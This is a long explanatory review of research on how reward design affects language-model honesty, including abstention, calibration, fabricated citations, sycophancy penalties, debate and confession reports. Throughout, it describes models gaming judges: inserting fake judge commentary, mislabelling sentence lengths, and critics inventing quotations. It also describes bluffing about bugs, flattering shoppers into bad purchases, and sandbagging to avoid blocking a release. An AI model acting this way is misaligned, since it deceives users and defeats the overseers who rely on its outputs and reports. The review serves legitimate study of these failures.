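| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 39.5% | 0.177 |

Rewarding honest confidence did not make the model worse at mathematics. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a pass-or-fail reward will produce an overconfident model. The model rewarded only for correctness was badly overconfident, but it had been slightly more overconfident before training, so in this case the reward failed to correct the overconfidence rather than causing it.

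### What abstention costs

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a simpler reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. For comparison, they also trained both models with a reward that gave −1 for abstentions as well as mistakes, which favours guessing just as the 1-and-0 rule does. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents.

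| Model and test | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG, with documents | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| | Correctness only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| | Abstention scores 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, average of four sets, no documents | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Correctness only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Abstention scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

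Training only for correctness, without rewarding approval, almost eliminated abstention. Without documents, Qwen gave more right answers after this training than after RLHF (28.6% against 21.8%), but it was less trustworthy in that it also gave more wrong ones (70.6% against 62.5%).

When abstention scored 0, Llama's rate of right answers was 3.7 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training, and its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. Qwen's right answers fell by 10 points and its wrong answers by almost 58, but it declined more than two thirds of the questions. Someone who can quickly check a suggestion might prefer a model that guesses.

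Developers can adjust this tradeoff by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence exceeds (1 + a)/2. Raising a from −0.5 to 0.5 moves that threshold from 25% to 75%. When Wei and colleagues made this change for Llama on CRAG, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 50.5%.

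Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a worse trade-off in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, again scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers −1.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence at which answering pays | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
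| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Granite answered about 47% of the questions correctly before training. If it cannot predict which questions it will get right, it has about a 47% chance on each, so it should answer all of them when the threshold is 37.5% and none when it is 50%. Its behaviour came close to that. Qwen changed more gradually, but at the highest abstention reward its rates of right and wrong answers had each fallen by about 17 percentage points compared with the untrained model given the same option to abstain. Rewarding abstention works well only if the model can at least partly predict which questions it will answer correctly. Differences of a few points mean little because the tests used only about 100 questions.

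A model also has to abstain sometimes before training can reinforce abstaining. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite initially answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. The algorithm compares eight sampled answers to each problem, so only about one group in 400 would have contained an abstention. After training, Granite never abstained, and its share of right answers rose from 46% to 66%. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", before training it with a lower reward for abstaining. It abstained 39% of the time, but only 35% of its answers were right. The share of wrong answers was 8 percentage points lower than without this preparation, and the share of right answers was 31 points lower.

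### When a program can check only one verdict

Some rewards are verifiable for one answer and not for its opposite. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, had models read a Python function and call it correct or buggy. A model that answers "buggy" must supply an input on which the function fails. A program checks the input, and the model earns r if it works. Tests can show that a program is wrong but cannot prove it right, so in this experiment "correct" always earned b, unchecked. If a model's counterexamples are valid a share p of the time, reporting a bug earns p · r on average and overlooking it earns b. Honest reporting pays when

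p · r / b > 1.

Before this training, p was 73.5% for one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. If both verdicts earned the same reward, the model would gain by passing every buggy program. Removing that incentive would require r to be at least 1.36 times b. Bottman and Oblomkov ran the comparison in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and abstention on school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model almost always bluffing. Runs below the threshold generally ended that way, unless the model became good enough at the honest task before it stopped attempting it.

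In one of the logic tasks, a probe fitted before training could still recover the right verdict from a model that no longer gave it, so the bluffing models had not simply lost track of the facts. Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the opposite error. When the reward was three times the threshold, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The models were small, and the researchers deliberately left one verdict unchecked. The experiment shows that a reward with no human judge can make a model dishonest, but it did not measure how often developers use such rewards.

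### Fabricated citations: ignorance or incentive?

A model may invent an answer because it has no internal information that the question is unanswerable, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they produced their first word. They compared the scores of two tokens: the most likely one to begin an answer and the most likely one to begin an admission of ignorance. The difference between the scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model and dataset, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier that read a few of the model's internal components made the right choice 12.2 points more often. The models therefore contained some information about unanswerability that did not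 affect their decisions. The study does not show whether training rewards caused this.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to determine whether models invent citations because they don't know real ones or because training rewards invention. Naboulsi fixed the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US case law, scientific papers and medicine, and were split equally among well-known works, obscure but real works, and works that do not exist. Models are unlikely to have memorised the obscure works, so they can rarely give a real citation for either the obscure or the nonexistent ones. Naboulsi reasoned that ignorance alone should produce similar behaviour on both, whereas a reward for fabrication should make fabrication rise most steeply on the obscure works.

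The models were two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2, each at four stages of training. On the obscure works, the share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones, but it did not rise significantly faster than on well-known works. A repeat of the analysis with three more models had a better chance of detecting the predicted effect but did not find it either, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

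The main prediction failed, but this doesn't rule out an incentive. A reward that favoured answers with more citations would apply equally in all three groups, so it could produce the same broad rise.

The timing suggests that preferences are not the main cause of fabrication. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base models' after supervised fine-tuning, before any judge had compared answers, and 17 times after preference training. They stayed at 17 times through the final stage, which for both Tülu models was a short period of grading for correctness with verifiable rewards. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama on correct answers to factual questions, with no abstentions among them, similarly raised its share of wrong answers without documents from 53% to 75%. Imitating people who know the answer apparently teaches a model to answer even when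 it lacks the information.

Naboulsi's clearest result came from asking for at least two citations, which raised fabrication in the models given further training from 34% of answers to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. Three of the four base models fabricated less when asked for citations, largely because they stopped citing anything, but the fourth fabricated more. Instruction-following could explain the result, since a model that complies with a request for sources it doesn't have will invent them. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

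### Questions without an answer key

Many questions people ask a chatbot have no stored answer to grade against. Even when there is one, it may cover only part of what makes a response accurate. A program that checked the investment fund's return against a database would pass the misleading answer, because the fund did gain 40% last year. Long answers are also harder to grade, since a biography may contain fifty claims. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting the whole biography as an error if any claim is false, but acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural.

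Developers can extend grading by having a language model look for evidence, but such graders make mistakes. Naboulsi's first checker searched databases for each citation and agreed with hand-made labels on 46% of a sample. Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96%. On a later sample with more fabrications, the combined system missed 22% of them, and 22% of the citations it called fabricated were real. Partway through the study, the system also started calling more citations fabricated, and Naboulsi could not establish why.

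A penalty for guessing is weaker when the grader accepts some wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and not answering scores 0. A model should then answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If the grader accepts a fifth of wrong answers at random, a wrong answer loses 2.2 points on average, and the threshold falls to about 69%. Predictable errors are worse because a model can learn which made-up answers the grader accepts.

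Training on checkable questions might also help with questions that can't be checked, if what the model learns carries over. Caution seems to carry over better than knowledge. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The training had lowered its calibration error there from 0.821 to 0.459, while its accuracy stayed near 6%. They describe this as comparable to some leading models of the time, but GPT-5's error was 0.098, and a model with an error of 0.459 is still far too confident. After Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model on factual questions, it gave slightly more right answers and fewer wrong ones on school mathematics problems.

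Training a model to admit ignorance on one kind of question can also make it decline other kinds that it could have answered. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Llama to say "I don't know" to the factual questions it had failed to answer correctly. That copy then declined 91% of the school mathematics problems and solved 2%, while the original model solved 83%.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics, graded for correctness, with training on chat prompts, scored by a reward model. The chat training improved mathematics and code nearly as much as the mathematics training did. But grading for correctness improved open-ended answers only up to a point, whichever prompts were used, and further gains needed a reward model. Since the experiments started from base models, some of the shared gain may have come from learning to answer questions at all. Judges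 decided which open-ended answers were better, so the result shows that correctness grading does not fully teach a model to satisfy judges, but not whether the model became more accurate on those questions.

The other transfer tests, SimpleQA and school mathematics, have the opposite limitation. Both have answer keys, which researchers need to measure accuracy, so they show how well training carries over to a new subject but not how well it carries over to questions that nobody can grade.

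### Which part comes from preferences

When a program checks answers against a key, human preferences for agreement, comfort or confident prose no longer affect the score, so any problems that remain have another cause. If the key is right, the model is no longer rewarded for endorsing a popular myth. It can still be rewarded for guessing and for verdicts that nobody checks, and it may still have learned to simulate its evaluator. These problems arise with any score that leaves out part of what accuracy requires, including human approval.

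A developer who combines a correctness reward with human ratings may get more confident guesses than either would produce alone. The correctness reward encourages the model to guess when it is unsure and is the same with or without a caveat, while people's preference for confident answers encourages the model to drop the caveat. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to overstate confidence where there is a known answer to score against. Elsewhere, developers still depend on judges, whose preferences then affect the reward.

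## Methods for making approval depend on accuracy

When there is no answer key, a developer can still give judges more evidence, have a critic point out mistakes before the judges decide, or correct the reward for a known bias. These methods rely on judges but are meant to make the accurate answer score best. They can help when a judge is biased or lacks evidence. It is less clear how they affect a model's behaviour on questions that nobody judged.

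### Rating advice after the outcome

The shopping assistant that learned to say yes got its high ratings before customers found out what they had bought. *RLHS* proposes collecting the rating afterwards. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and might harm people, so a language model simulates the outcomes. The simulated customer reads the advice, decides whether to buy, learns whether the product has the feature they wanted, and then rates the assistant.

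The timing of a rating matters because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can influence those expectations. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and a certain model has a 20% chance of being suitable. Buying it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so a well-informed customer would buy nothing and get 0. If the assistant persuades the customer that the chance is 90%, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A rating based on expectations would give the assistant 0.8 for misleading the customer and 0 for honesty, while a rating based on outcomes would give it an average of −0.6 for misleading the customer.

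An inaccurate simulation can still remove this incentive. The model that simulates outcomes doesn't need to see the conversation, so nothing the assistant says can change that model's errors. But the errors still affect the reward. If the simulator overrates one brand, the assistant can get a higher reward by steering customers towards it.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to simulate the customers and the outcomes of their decisions. Each decision's true value was 1 for the cheapest suitable option, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for an unsuitable option. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true value, whereas training on hindsight ratings raised both.

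Researchers tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs, and those who bought something could return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
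| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer comparing the two assistants by their immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference. Participants chose from a short menu of questions and read prewritten replies, so the study did not test open conversation.

Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, the average score was 0.44 for the original Llama 3, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed less, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.700 with immediate ratings and 0.667 with hindsight ratings.

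Hindsight mainly addresses missing evidence, and it works only if a bad answer has consequences that the judge can notice. Someone who believes that Einstein failed mathematics may never face any. The simulator must also predict the consequences correctly. In the shopping task, the researchers had a table of product features, but a simulator that reproduces a popular misconception about vitamins might describe patients who recover after taking them.

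### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

More evidence may not help if the judge knows the facts but still prefers agreement. For this case, Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), where λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}.

The symbols mean the same as in their covariance theorem, where training increases agreement if m₁ is larger than m₀. If m₁ is not larger, the penalty is zero. In the earlier example where training raised agreement from 30% to 53%, the formula gives λ = 0.49, which equals the reward gap, so agreement stays at 30%.

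Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the base policy does, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy ordinary training would produce. One part of that divergence comes from the change in the total share of agreeing answers, and the other from changes in the relative frequencies of answers within the agreeing and correcting groups. Subtracting the same λ from the reward of every agreeing answer doesn't change those relative frequencies, so the second part is zero. The penalty lowers the total share of agreeing answers only as far as the limit requires. Training can still favour clear corrections over muddled ones, as it would without the penalty.

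The same property has a drawback, because training can still favour persuasive falsehoods over clumsy ones. In the earlier case where 1% of the agreeing answers start out unusually persuasive, the penalty at β = 1 is 0.73, which holds agreement at 30%, the same as before training. But the persuasive answers grow from 1% to 71% of the agreeing ones, or from 0.3% to 21% of all answers.

The penalty doesn't make the model less sycophantic than the base policy, although a developer could choose a larger λ. Calculating λ for each question would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that prevents agreement from rising on average, but they did not train a model with it.

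Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward. A chatbot wrote feedback on 300 poems, sometimes after the user had said "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged whether these remarks made the feedback more positive than it was without them. The researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, and less under the corrected one.

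The experiment shows that a developer can reduce deference, but not that the answers became more accurate, because a poem has no answer key. Best-of-N selection also doesn't let a model learn to exploit the probe's errors, as reinforcement learning might. Papadatos and Freedman mention an earlier attempt to fine-tune models on answers that ignored the user's opinion. It reduced sycophancy by about 20% on one set of survey questions but did not reduce it on questions about politics and philosophy.

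To use the penalty against factual errors, a developer needs a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with the user, and has to know which beliefs are false. A detector can easily miss an answer that endorses a myth through selective emphasis, and training may then favour such answers. If the developer can't tell which beliefs are false, the penalty would also apply when a model agrees with users who are right.

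### Setting two models against each other

Debate can be used even when the developer doesn't know which answer is wrong. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true, useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

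In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate is meant to continue until neither side can change the judge's mind.

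Irving and colleagues base their argument on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A mathematical example shows why this might be true. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. She then has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above. The true counts are 15 and 10, so she must misstate at least one to reach 26. Bob picks a half that she has misstated, she divides it and gives counts again, and after about seven rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add up the counts and check that number. With a billion numbers, the game would take about 30 rounds.

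They express the general idea in terms of computational complexity. Let H be a judge who can check a short argument. If a single model argues for its answer, the judge can settle questions of the form

there is an argument x such that H(q, x) = 1.

If a second model can reply, the form becomes

there is an argument x such that for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough rounds, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one model's argument is limited to the class NP, which computer scientists generally believe is smaller. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge always evaluates the last step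 correctly, which a tired or biased person may not do.

They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from only a few pixels. When two debaters chose which six pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could reveal misleading pixels but not false ones, whereas a debater using ordinary language can invent a quotation.

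In the prime-number game, Bob must know the true counts to spot the false half, and working them out may take an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced versions of debate in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially more.

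### How people judge debates

Experiments with people usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer the researchers assigned at random. As in ordinary RLHF, the judge hears only one side.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, then judged them again after questioning either one GPT-4o adviser (consultancy) or two (debate). Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

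In the consultancy sessions, a single persuasive model often misled people. When participants were right and the consultant argued for the false answer, only 49% still gave the right answer afterwards. When participants were wrong and the consultant argued for the truth, 75% changed to the right answer. Debate misled fewer people, but between 12% and 20% of participants who had been right still gave the wrong answer afterwards, depending on how confident they had been. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream views (15.2 percentage points) but could have been due to chance for sceptics (4.7 points).

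In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

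The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so merely making people unsure could have produced about half of its gain. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Participants who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall, so a developer could give their verdicts more weight in training.

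Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue over who committed the crime in four detective stories with known solutions. Without changing the evidence in the story, they rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use professional jargon, contain logical fallacies, or fix the judge's attention on an early piece of information. The rewriting moved the verdicts of 369 people towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the side was right or wrong.

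If an honest debater would otherwise win 55% of the time, a shift of that size would make the dishonest debater win most debates. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the average rewrite would probably have less effect, but training also reinforces tactics that win. The experiment did not test whether the advantage disappears when both sides use the same tricks, as trained debaters presumably would.

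### Debate in training, with a weaker model as judge

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models to debate at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved mathematics problems and another criticised the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its answer, and the critic's was the share against it. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

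Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

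The solver trained without a critic learned to include commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checks became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

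The critic also exploited the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words, but the limit also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge.

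They also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, the usual format of preference training. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster than a judge that assessed a single solution, because the choice between solutions depended on qualities other than correctness. This was a side experiment on mathematics, but it suggests that for questions with a right answer, asking a judge whether a solution is correct may be safer than asking which of two is better.

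A developer may not need a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges who heard only the model that had proposed an answer with judges who also heard a critic. The proposer defended its own answer rather than an assigned one, which makes the comparison fairer than one with a consultant who has to lie half the time. On programming problems and visual puzzles, the critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes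 reported flaws that didn't exist.

In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked the answer much less often after seeing a critique, and relied on the critique instead. With only five pairings, this explanation is only a hypothesis, but before relying on a critic, developers can test whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its claims.

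Debate can also mislead an AI judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that could be due to chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. When a judge would already answer most questions correctly, skilled arguments for wrong answers can change more of its correct answers to incorrect ones.

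### A separate report, scored only for honesty

Debate relies on a second model to find mistakes, whereas OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes asking the model that gave the answer to report its own. After answering, the model writes a confession in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed each one and where it was unsure. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

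An honesty reward applied directly to the answer would have to compete with everything else that affects the answer's score. Suppose a programming task is too hard for the model, but the model can write code that tricks the grader half the time and earns 1 point when it succeeds. An answer that admits failure earns nothing for the task. Now add an honesty reward of w, and suppose the judge accepts a true admission 90% of the time and a false claim of success 50% of the time. Cheating and hiding it earns 0.5 + 0.5w on average, whereas admitting failure earns 0.9w. Honesty scores higher only if w is greater than 1.25, so the honesty reward must count for more than the task itself. If the honesty reward instead applies to a separate report, the model earns the same 0.5 for the task whether or not the report admits the cheating, so honesty scores higher for any positive w.

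Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the report's judge can also be fooled. They argue that honesty only has to be an easier way to score well than fooling the judge. Admitting to a trick is usually easy because the model can point to the line of code that does it. Checking one specific admission is also easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

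OpenAI tested this by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with a weak judge grading both its answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

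Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so if it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have left 22% of its misbehaviour unreported. In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that in most tests, training made the model more likely to admit misbehaviour. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers without admitting that it did so to stay below a score that would have blocked its release.

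If the judge of a confession shares a false belief with the judge of the answer, both face the same difficulty. Suppose a model knows that Einstein passed mathematics but repeats the myth that he failed because the answer's judge believes it. If the model confesses, a judge who believes the myth may mark the confession as wrong, while a report of "no errors" would seem correct. A commenter on the version that Barak, Wu and colleagues posted to a discussion forum similarly objected that the model may become a human simulator, like the reporter in the diamond example, and that checking its report that all is well is as hard as checking the answer.

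Other readers disagreed about how serious this is. One argued that training mostly strengthens behaviour the model learned in pretraining, and that honest reporting could prevail even if some rewards were wrong. Another replied that training works well despite random errors in the rewards, but not when errors consistently favour the same alternative to honest reporting, as people's mistakes favour the human simulator. OpenAI's experiments don't settle the dispute, because they covered misbehaviour that researchers could identify.

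Confessions also don't make the answers more accurate. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't detected. A model that has learned a myth as fact won't report it as an error. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer a developer's questions in its report but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. When a model can detect that it has guessed or cut a corner, a confession gives the user or developer a warning that is missing from the answer.

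### Written principles and AI judges

Debate and confessions can both use AI judges, which apply a standard the developer has written down. Shapira and colleagues think their results support feedback based on explicit rules or model oversight, because such feedback need not inherit annotators' biases. The developer can write a rule that a polite correction scores higher than agreement with a false belief. Other people can read that rule and object to it, which is harder with the unstated preferences of 40 contractors.

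However, a written rule doesn't give the judge any new evidence. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had about as clear a rule as possible, which was to decide whether the final answer was correct. The solver still learned to win approval with wrong answers, because the judge couldn't tell that they were wrong.

AI judges also have biases. Elasky and colleagues cite research in which strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but tended to favour long answers, answers shown in a particular position, and their own answers. As noted earlier, AI judges also favoured agreeable answers more strongly than people did. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o judged debates with 69.8% accuracy, almost the same as the human participants' 70.1%. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave the AI judges descriptions of people with different backgrounds and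 beliefs to imitate.

A judge may also follow a mistaken instruction too faithfully. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a subject, then asked it to judge specific claims. It was right 91% of the time with the true belief and 13% with the false one. Reading a debate lowered its accuracy with the false belief to 8%. The model was role-playing, so these figures don't show what it represented as true. But they show that the instructions given to an AI judge can outweigh the arguments it reads. If a developer's written principles contain a factual mistake, or rank social harmony above correcting people, the judge may apply that mistake or ranking to every answer.

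Developers can also give the model written principles in training, but it may learn from the reward to ignore them. Kenton and colleagues told some of their critics to act as an "honest broker", confirming correct solutions and objecting only to serious flaws. They told others to make the strongest possible case against every solution. Both kinds of critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Early in training, the critics often conceded that a solution was right. By the end they rarely did, and they behaved the same way under both sets of instructions.

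OpenAI also rewards answers for things other than following written policies, including the user approval that probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. If a rule against flattery subtracts 0.5 points from an answer's score and users' enthusiasm adds 0.7, flattery still gains 0.2. The rule reduces the incentive to flatter, but reversing it would require a larger penalty or less weight on users' ratings.
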